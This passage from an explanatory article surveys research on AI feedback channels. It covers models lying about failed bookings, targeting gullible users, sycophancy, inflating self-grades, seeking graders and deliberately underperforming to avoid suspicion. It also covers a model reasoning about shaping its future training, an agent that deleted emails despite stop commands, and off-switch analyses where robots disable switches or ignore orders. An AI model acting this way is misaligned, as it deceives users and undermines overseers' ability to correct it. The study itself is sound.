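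The cause is also uncertain. A chat model reads a conversation as one long text in which special markers show whose turn it is. Since its early training covers text of every kind, it can write the user's side of a conversation as easily as its own. One of Young's commenters suspects the markers sometimes fail, and the model then continues as if it were the user. Dwyer at first blamed the program around the model for labelling the model's private reasoning as user messages. He became less sure when people reported similar behaviour in other companies' products, often in conversations that were nearly too long for the model to handle.

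Controlled tests suggest that models are bad at keeping track of speakers. In *Who Said What*, a test from *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), a model has to identify who sent an earlier message in a conversation. Messages with content typical of a different sender can fool models, as can messages with imitation markers around them, and models seem to rely only rarely on the genuine markers. If a model identifies speakers partly by style, it may well mistake a sentence it wrote in a user's style for the user's own.

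The confusion can also occur when models share information without exchanging text. Xu (2026), in *Mine or Yours?*, gave two copies of a model different private priorities and let one read the other's cache, the stored internal results of processing a text. In one arrangement, the reader gave its partner's priority as its own in about half of its answers, even though the original text stated whose priority it was. A different arrangement reduced the rate to 5% in one model, but only to 43% in another.

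A message mistaken for someone else's does more damage if it persists. According to *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks.

At the waterworks, the learner might end a summary with the question "Should I leave out repaired faults from now on?" and then write "Yes, please" underneath itself. If it saves that answer as one of the operator's preferences, it will reread the answer every morning. A value learner that mistook the answer for the operator's would leave out repaired faults because its goal is to do what the operator asks.

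## What have experiments with language models shown?

Users came across self-written messages by chance, so nobody knows how common they are. Researchers can measure such behavior by building a feedback channel with a known weakness, training a model on it and counting how often the model exploits the weakness. Since 2024 they have tested several parts of the feedback channel this way, including the person who gives the feedback.

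### Training on ratings from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A training method called KTO then made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

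In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the tool and tends to give a thumbs-down if the model mentions the error. The model learned to say the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

In a second setting, modelled on therapy, users describe a temptation such as drugs or theft and reward the assistant for supporting it. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes explained how to act on the temptation. In a third, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who try it enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the last setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

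The four settings each affect the link between what the assistant does and what the user thinks of it differently. The user with the imaginary ticket would withdraw the thumbs-up on learning that the ticket doesn't exist, whereas the user in the therapy setting knows exactly what the assistant said and likes it.

The starting model behaved well almost everywhere, and new behaviour arose during training only through random variation in the model's answers, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

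### Two users in a hundred

Most people in a therapy-like conversation would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with a majority of users who rewarded sound advice and a "gameable" minority who rewarded encouragement to take drugs. The descriptions of the gameable users contained hints that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent.

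Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target these users when their descriptions differed from other users' in ways that didn't hint at gullibility.

Training favours this because a model that adapts to each user gets the highest average rating. Suppose each user gives a 1 to the kind of answer they like and a 0 to the other kind. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98, one that encourages everyone averages 0.02, and one that adapts to the user averages 1. A company watching the average would see it rise from 0.98 to 1, even though the model had started to harm every gameable user.

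Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did little better at revealing the change. Scores often stayed the same even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and models trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. General tests are unlikely to contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

Paid raters are somewhat safer in this respect, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater judging it and can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. At the waterworks, the same operator scores every summary, so the learner can adapt to that person's weaknesses.

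### When a judge screens the ratings

One of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix in examples from standard safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the public tests, so the models looked safer than they were.

The other approach was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. That is harder to catch because a remark about bad weather in New York can be sincere.

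In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed much of the openly harmful material. The model could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations the judge let through.

The researchers also let a trained model write private reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always defended harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said, even though training had not included any such reasoning. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. The written reasoning doesn't establish whether the capture was deliberate, because it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

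The experiments show what this kind of training does when some people reward harmful answers, but not how many real people do so. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting in which users enjoy the harmful act is unrealistic, and most conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not increase the harm. Williams and colleagues also point to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which found that training on people's ratings can teach a model to convince real people that its wrong answers are right.

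### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, five months after that work appeared, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. According to OpenAI, an updated version of GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

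OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. It believes that the changes in this update, including the addition of a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen without any fault in a single signal. Say the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the signal from users' thumbs scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the thumbs have a share w of the total weight, training favours flattery when

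$$0.3\,w > 0.2\,(1-w)$$

which is when w is above 40%. At 35% the model would learn to be frank and at 45% to flatter, although nobody's opinion of either answer had changed.

Users' reactions also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI's internal test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because trial users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. Training had already pushed the model towards what users liked, so their approval in the trial was weak evidence that the model was good for them.

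This was OpenAI's early account of its own mistake, not an experiment. The company didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so no one outside can tell how much that signal contributed to the flattery. OpenAI also suspected that stored memories of users made the flattery worse in some cases.

OpenAI wrote in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with users who regret a bad decision a week later, but not with those who are still happy with a model that agrees with them. OpenAI also promised to test models for sycophancy before launching them and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping its launch.

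### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment had no person for the models to influence. It compared models whose grades counted as their reward, models whose grades did not, and a control group that gave no grades and received the true score as its reward.

The experiment used two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. The true score for a summary came from ROUGE, which measures how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary.

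When Llama's own grade was the reward on the summarising task, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its true score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control group. The training method helps explain why the summaries were so poor. Each update treated the answer and the grade as one attempt, so a bad summary earned as much reward as a good one if both were followed by the same high grade. Once nearly every grade was close to 1, the reward no longer distinguished good summaries from bad ones.

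Grades exceeded true scores by only about 0.20 on the film reviews, compared with 0.92 on summaries. When the grades had no effect on the reward, models did not overrate themselves on reviews or arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more tempting when honest work earns little reward. They prove that if honest work earns at most r on average, full marks earn at least 1 − r more. This minimum gain is 0.8 when r is 0.2, but only 0.05 when r is 0.95.

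Models that inflated their own grades sometimes still did the task. Mistral, for example, got 75% of its arithmetic right while grading itself too generously. A learner at the waterworks that fills in its own scores might therefore keep writing decent summaries, which would give the operator little reason to check the score file.

ROUGE gives low scores even to good summaries if they use different words from the reference, so a model that gives its summary 0.75 when ROUGE gives 0.20 may be less overconfident than the gap suggests. The comparison between conditions is more informative, because this problem affects both equally. The experiment also made interference as easy as possible, since the model was asked for a number and only had to write a higher one. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would search for a score file that nobody had mentioned.

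### Reaching the score from outside

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned milder tricks, such as flattery, would go on to tamper with its reward. Williams and colleagues describe the experiment as using a carefully designed series of training tasks, and say that serious tampering was very rare. The experiment showed that a model could move from influencing people to interfering with the record of its reward, but it did not show that this was likely.

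Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in production training as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models behave worse in situations unlike those they trained on. They attribute this to models coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed partly remedies the problem by narrowing the gap between what developers want and what they reward. Later work found that this can still have unwanted effects on behaviour in other situations.

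Højmark and colleagues collect several cases in which more recent models also sought out the tests or answers used to grade them, without an experiment designed to make them do so. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a secret set of tests. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

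Reading the grader is different from changing it. If the waterworks learner reads the operator's private list of things to check and writes its summary to match, the score still comes from the operator's judgement and the file is accurate. This is reward hacking, but the feedback channel is intact. The Mythos case comes closer to interfering with the human end of the channel, because the model chose its answer partly to stop anyone from finding out how it got that answer.

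### Whose wishes does the model follow?

These cases don't show whether reward training makes models pursue reward in general, which is the main point on which Cohen and Turner disagree. This is hard to test because a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is a high grade behave the same way whenever the grader rewards help.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. Telling a model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because capable models recognise that they are being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

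Researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and company memos. For one copy of a model, the documents described OpenAI's automatic grader as rewarding a compact way of building lists in Python, and users as preferring ordinary loops. For a second copy, these preferences were swapped. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what users preferred but not how any AI behaved, so the models had no example to copy.

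Both copies then wrote programs, and the researchers compared how often each used the compact style:

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader: compact, users: loops})-R(\text{grader: loops, users: compact})$$

Here R is the share of programs in the compact style. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the users, and a negative gap means it follows the users more. For their main results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that they could compare tasks on which a model already strongly preferred one style with other tasks.

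The experiment depends on the conflict between the two parties. In an earlier version, each model read about only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required the compact style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, if a value learner at the waterworks heard that the scoring program favoured long pages, it might reasonably take this as evidence that the operator liked them. It would have to choose between the program and the operator only if it also knew that the operator wanted short pages.

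The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had been trained to please.

### The promise experiment

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to models saved at different stages of the training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's wishes grew as training went on, while the other parties' influence relative to one another changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others.

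One experiment used honesty instead of programming style. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and had to break the promise to complete its task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Ratio of the odds |
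|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts. The late model had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the first set hardly changed its behaviour. The second set made it honest nearly all the time, even though, according to those documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task. Its honesty seems to have depended largely on whether it thought the grader would reward honesty.

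Both sets of documents reduced the early model's rate to well below its starting level. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest, regardless of the documents' claims about rewards. That doesn't explain the late model's large difference between conditions, but it makes the absolute percentages harder to interpret.

The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the grader's supposed wishes changed its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning to cheat on tests seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in general, as the Anthropic study would suggest.

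These results are the best evidence so far that reward training can strengthen the motive for taking over a feedback channel. However, the o3 that people used had more training than the late o3 model. Nearly all the tests involved programming, where models get a lot of reward training and can often see how their work will be marked. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader. On some tasks, the models seldom recalled what they had read.

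In the promise experiment, the model tried to earn approval by doing what it thought the grader liked. It did not take control of the grade, and every part of the feedback channel worked as designed. By Turner's standard, the o3 results are partial evidence of a model pursuing reward over its task, but not of one trying to influence the reward signal.

### Why more training might favour reward-seeking

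A model could earn high rewards by learning each task well, without thinking about graders, so it isn't obvious why the grader's influence should grow. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses such questions with a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework against training runs. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

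A simplified calculation, which is much cruder than their framework, gives the idea. Suppose that a model thinks about what its grader wants in a share p of its attempts. Those attempts earn a on average and the others earn b. Under a simple rule of selection, each round of training multiplies the odds of the habit by a fixed factor:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\,a-b}$$

If the habit starts at 1% and is worth an extra 0.1 in reward, it reaches 50% after about 46 rounds. But if the model becomes just as good at the task without thinking about the grader, a and b become equal and the habit stops spreading.

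If the same amount of training is divided among ten kinds of task, a skill that helps with only one kind gets a tenth of the practice, so b rises more slowly. Thinking about the grader helps with all ten, so that habit still gets practice on every task. Its advantage therefore lasts longer, which gives the habit more time to spread.

At the waterworks, a learner that only writes fault summaries could become very good at them without modeling the scores at all. For one that also drafts letters, plans shifts and orders parts, it might be easier to learn what the operator rewards and apply that to every task. This is fine as long as the operator rewards the right things, but it gives the scores a larger role in the learner's decisions.

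### Reasoning about the next model

Some models consider how training will use their grade, as well as the grade itself. Højmark and Newman (2026) report this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, based on transcripts from standard tests at Apollo Research. GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned that misbehaving now might be reinforced and make similar behaviour more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models.

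In the reported cases, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers shared. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, avoid correction and pursue its own aims afterwards. The researchers' best guess is that the habit developed from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during training, but they haven't shown this.

This kind of reasoning could let a learner control the effect of typed feedback without tampering with it. When the new manager wants three lines a day, the learner that cares about complete lists could write three lines for as long as it thinks the scores are used in training. The operator would honestly give it high scores, and those scores would not lead training to change its aim. It could go back to long lists once it believed training had stopped.

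### Induced and spontaneous behaviour

Even in an artificial experiment, some of the behaviour can come from the model. The experiments differ in how much the researchers supplied:

| Finding | What researchers supplied | What the model developed |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about bookings | Simulated users who couldn't see the failed booking | The lies, and later the hints not to travel |
| Harm to 2% of users | A minority who rewarded harmful answers | The ability to pick them out |
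| Inflated self-grades | A rule that made the grade the reward | The habit of grading itself too highly |
| Broken promises | False beliefs about what the grader wanted | A growing tendency to follow the grader |

The table excludes the GPT-4o update, GLM-5.3's reasoning, and the messages that coding agents wrote in their users' names, because no researcher set out to produce them. Of these, the GPT-4o update is the clearest example of real people's ratings helping to shape a model that then won their approval, but even there, nobody has isolated the effect of the ratings.

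OpenAI's observations are further evidence that models can attend to automatic graders without researchers planning it. OpenAI writes that by the end of capabilities training, some models reasoned about tests so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. A model might also correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it would be rewarded for following every instruction, including the dangerous ones it should have refused.

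Højmark and colleagues tested models from two stages of the o3 run, using tests designed to reveal an interest in grading. The models mentioned the grader in about 30% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in about 40%. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the user's request. The researchers chose the published examples for their clarity. The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the tests contained many clues about grading.

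Models don't always write down their thoughts about being graded. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of awareness of grading in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on, and that these differences grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This suggests that the model was using what it knew about the grader, though it could have used that knowledge for honest work as well as for cheating.

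## Why can a noise filter discard a real correction?

A channel that carries forged, misread and accidental messages seems to need a filter, a rule that discards, discounts or rewrites feedback that looks like noise, error or interference. A filter can let a false message through or discard a real one. Discarding a real message is harder to notice, because the operator sees only a learner that carries on as before.

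### A stray q

Yudkowsky argues for filtering with the example of an AI typing the word "friendly". After it types "fr", something unplanned puts a q on the screen. The AI might check whether it wanted the q, or whether "frqendly" is somehow an improvement. Unless it finds a specific reason to keep the q, it deletes it and types the i. Yudkowsky calls the q an extraneous cause, and his rule is to remove the effects of such causes so that the original plan goes through. He also counts bugs in the code, radiation that flips a bit of memory, and a design that doesn't do what its programmer pictured as extraneous causes. A learner that followed the rule would therefore want people to repair its faults.

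However, the AI in this example has access to the word it is trying to type, whereas a learner has to infer what the operator meant to type. This is easy for "Frqendly", which isn't a word, but harder for "Do not list repaired faults". A learner that assigns a very high probability to the operator wanting repaired faults in the summary could treat this sentence as a typo for "Do now list repaired faults". It would then change the t to a w and treat the result as what the operator meant.

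The filter needs a model of what the operator means, and the learner is building that model from the operator's messages. Filtering improves the messages when the model is right, but if the model is wrong, the messages that could correct it are the most likely to look like errors, because they differ from what the model predicts.

### One "stop" in eleven

A filter can discard real corrections even if its model of the channel is perfectly accurate. Suppose the waterworks has also given the learner the job of clearing old reports out of the fault database, and the operator can halt it at any turn by typing "stop". The operator means to do so in 1 turn in 1,000, and the channel records 99% of these commands. In 1% of the other turns, a "stop" appears that nobody meant, because of a slip, some pasted text or a faulty program. Over 100,000 turns, this gives:

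| | "Stop" appears in the record | No "stop" appears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator means to stop | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| The operator doesn't | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Of the 1,098 recorded stops, only 99 are genuine, so each has about a 9% chance of being real. The channel is right 99% of the time whether or not the operator wants to stop, but the operator wants to stop so rarely that false alarms outnumber real commands by about ten to one.

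A filter that keeps only the more likely reading of each message will therefore delete every "stop". It will still do well in an accuracy test, because it classifies 99.9% of all turns correctly, compared with 99.0% for a learner that obeys every recorded "stop". An engineer who chose between them on accuracy would choose the filter, which makes the command useless. The filter would let a "stop" through only if false ones appeared in fewer than about 0.1% of turns.

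### Saying it twice

The obvious remedy is for the operator to type "stop" again. Like any typed statement, a "stop" counts as evidence. It is 99 times as likely to appear when the operator means it, so each independent one multiplies the odds by 99:

$$\frac{1}{999}\times 99\times 99=\frac{9801}{999}\approx 9.8$$

Two stops are therefore genuine with a probability of about 91%, and three with about 99.9%. These figures assume that an operator who means the command will keep typing it. If half of operators type it only once, a learner that requires it twice will miss half of the genuine commands.

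The calculation also assumes that separate faults produce separate false stops. A stuck key, or a program that keeps resending the same line, produces the second "stop" along with the first. The next table shows how quickly this spoils the benefit of repetition, if a stuck key always repeats itself:

| Share of false stops that come from a stuck key | Chance that two stops are genuine | Chance that three are |
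|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 47% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| All | 9% | 9% |

Even if a stuck key causes only a tenth of false stops, no amount of repetition raises the probability that the command is real above one half. By the third "stop", nearly all the other false alarms have been ruled out, leaving about as many stuck keys as real commands.

Repeating a correction works better if the operator does it in a way the fault couldn't produce. If the suspected fault is a stuck key, for example, the operator could type "leave the database alone" or phone the control room. The learner could also ask the operator to type a randomly chosen word. These checks take time, though, and the learner could do more damage if it keeps deleting reports while it waits.

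### What each mistake costs

The accuracy test counts an ignored command and a needless halt as equally bad, which they rarely are. Let p be the probability that a recorded "stop" is genuine, L the cost of ignoring a genuine one and H the cost of halting for nothing. The learner should obey when

$$p\,L>(1-p)\,H$$

With p at 9%, this means obeying the first "stop" if L is more than about ten times H. After a second, independent "stop", L only has to be more than about a tenth of H.

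If a needless halt wastes 5 minutes, and ignoring a real command means spending 4 hours restoring deleted reports, L is 48 times H. Over the 100,000 turns, a learner that obeys every "stop" wastes about 87 hours, nearly all of it on false alarms. A learner that filters out every "stop" is right more often but wastes 400 hours, more than four times as much. If the learner only pauses and asks, H falls to the few seconds the operator needs to reply, which strengthens the case for obeying.

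The rule depends on who sets L. If the learner estimates L from its own view of the task and is convinced the old reports are worthless, it will set L close to zero and ignore the command. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Under its proposal, the machine should never block a shutdown the person wants or cause one the person doesn't want. Following this idea, the waterworks could fix L in advance, so that the learner's opinion of the old reports would no longer affect whether it obeyed.

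### An instruction lost on the way

Software can also drop a real instruction without judging it to be an error. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its own. She had told it to confirm before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she said the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, when an agent condenses a long conversation so that the model can still read it. It then began deleting her emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

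She called it a "rookie mistake". According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, she had first tried the agent on a small practice inbox, and her real inbox was too large for the instructions she had relied on there. The incident database describes an attempt to delete emails, but OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were deleted.

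Compaction has to leave something out, and it can easily lose a short sentence from the start of a long job, even though it isn't meant to catch errors. A test on a short job wouldn't reveal this, because there is nothing to condense. It is less clear why the later stop commands failed. Typing them again didn't help, and Yue had to use a route outside the conversation.

### The off-switch game

The cost rule applies to a "stop" that has already arrived. A capable learner could also decide beforehand whether to leave the operator any means of stopping it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this decision. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is U, which may be negative. The person knows U, but the robot has only a range of guesses. The robot can disable its off switch and carry out the plan at once. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.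 Or it can announce the plan and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

The robot wants whatever is best for the person. If the person always chooses well, the plan goes ahead when U is positive and stops when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The robot then loses nothing by being switched off, because that happens only when the plan would have done harm.

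Suppose the learner can clear out a batch of reports. Clearing them out is worth 10 if nobody needs them and −40 if the operator does, and the learner puts the probability that nobody does at 90%. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. Waiting for an operator who never makes mistakes has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

An operator who sometimes gives the wrong answer reduces the value of waiting. The last column below gives the error rate at which the learner would do just as well by acting alone, if mistakes are equally likely in both directions:

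| Learner's confidence in its plan | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the operator never errs | Error rate at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 31% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.4% |

A learner that gives its plan a 99.9% chance of being right won't wait for an answer that is wrong 1% of the time. As in the earlier "stop" calculation, the penalty is 40 for ignoring a real command and 10 for halting needlessly. That ratio of 4 is too low to make the learner obey a single "stop", so it gains nothing by waiting for one. If the switch would force it to halt anyway, it has an incentive to disable the switch.

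Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose guesses about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan of value U go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the plan gets better, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose by waiting if the switch went off at random, as it might if lightning struck. The first term is the value of the person's judgement. It grows with the robot's uncertainty, and it disappears if the person's choices have nothing to do with how good the plan is. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which has no reason to offer the child a big red off switch.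 A learner that classed all stops as noise would be treating its operator in the same way.

Designers can't fix this by making the learner doubt everything. A robot that knows nothing about what the person wants can't pick a plan worth announcing, and the loss grows with the number of possible plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the person's choice. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this that a machine's deference depends on what other sources of information it has, as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

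### Keeping only the best guess

The filter in the "stop" example rounds a 9% chance down to zero. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied how such rounding affects the off-switch result. In their version, the robot learns a person's preferences from comparisons between pairs of options, some of them mistaken. They prove that if the person makes mistakes and the robot is certain of the person's preferences, letting the person decide is never the best choice. If asking carries a penalty, a robot that is certain won't ask even a person who never makes mistakes.

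Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 comparisons and then had to act, do nothing or let the person decide. A robot that kept only its single most likely estimate of the person's preferences never let the person decide. They equate this with estimating preferences using an ordinary neural network that gives no measure of its uncertainty. They recommend methods that track uncertainty, even crudely, because three such methods of differing precision led to much the same decisions.

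Uncertainty isn't always enough, because the operator may lack information that the learner has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example about deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. The AI knows whether the deletion program was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

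| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the person sees only a request to run a program. Their best policy is to refuse if they have the old version and agree if they have the new one, which earns 1 point on average. The pair averages 1.75 points if the AI runs old-version programs without asking and waits only with new-version ones, because a person with the old version would have refused the old-version program and lost the 3 points. The best arrangement has the AI bypass its own off switch half the time, even though nobody makes mistakes and every message arrives intact.

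Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can defer less when the person has more information, when the AI has less, or when the two can exchange a limited number of messages. Their game lasts a single turn, so it leaves out what the person could learn about the AI from watching it act without asking.

### Orders that fit no theory

The operator in the off-switch game can only say yes or no, but an operator who types sentences can give orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot should follow a person's orders. The robot in the paper uses the orders to infer what the person wants, then does whatever seems best by that estimate. The paper proves that following every order is the best policy only if the person never gives a bad one. If the person is error-prone, a robot with the right model gains by sometimes disobeying, and the more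 error-prone the person is, the more the robot gains in the long run.

Having the right model is a hard condition to meet. This kind of robot follows an order only if the ordered action is best under some goal it can represent. Suppose the waterworks learner assumes that the operator's satisfaction either rises or falls steadily with the length of a summary. A request for the longest or shortest page is consistent with one of those goals. But a medium-length page is not the best choice under either, so the learner will treat a request for one as a mistake, no matter how often the operator repeats it.

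Milli and colleagues simulated robots that left out some of the features people cared about, and others that considered irrelevant features too. The robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had simply followed orders. The robots with extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than if they had always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what matters to the operator should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

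They also found that one method of inference, maximum likelihood, favours obedience. It picks the goal that makes the person's orders most probable, without considering how plausible that goal was beforehand. In the "stop" example, it would compare 99% with 1%, ignore how rare genuine stops are, and obey. Milli and colleagues prove that if any robot of this type would follow a person's first order, one using maximum likelihood would too. Its actions also don't depend on how error-prone it assumes the person to be, so assuming that the operator makes many mistakes can't lead it to disobey. However, it obeys false stops as well, and as more orders come in, it too starts to follow only the ones it rates best.

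The robot can use this early obedience to test whether it is missing a feature the person cares about. It obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen to obey if each had been the first. If it would not nearly always have obeyed, it probably lacks such a feature, and it stays obedient. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. Under this test, a run of orders the learner can't explain counts against its own model rather than against the operator.

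*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small programming error can remove a robot's motive to obey. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot infers a person's goal from the person's actions. In Carey's example, the robot has a safe plan worth 1 and a bold plan worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which, so the bold plan is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot believes the bold plan is worth either 2 or 54.

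The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, as it should be under the theory, but it believes the bold plan is better for both values. If the person orders it to shut down, neither value of θ would make the order sensible to it. It therefore treats the order as one of the random choices it expects people to make less than 1% of the time, and carries on. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50 points. This lowers the average by 2.5, and since the person can't earn more than 2 in any other case, they would do better without the robot.

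Carey compares this with a robot that has the same fault but is built to halt on command, whatever it believes. The person can then order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it does something else. This approach earns 0.9 on average, but the advantage disappears if the robot can avoid situations in which the command works. Carey still argues that people need an off switch for cases where every other safeguard has failed. He argues that the switch should depend on one small component that engineers can check, rather than on all of the learner's beliefs being correct.

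### Reassurance from the same keyboard

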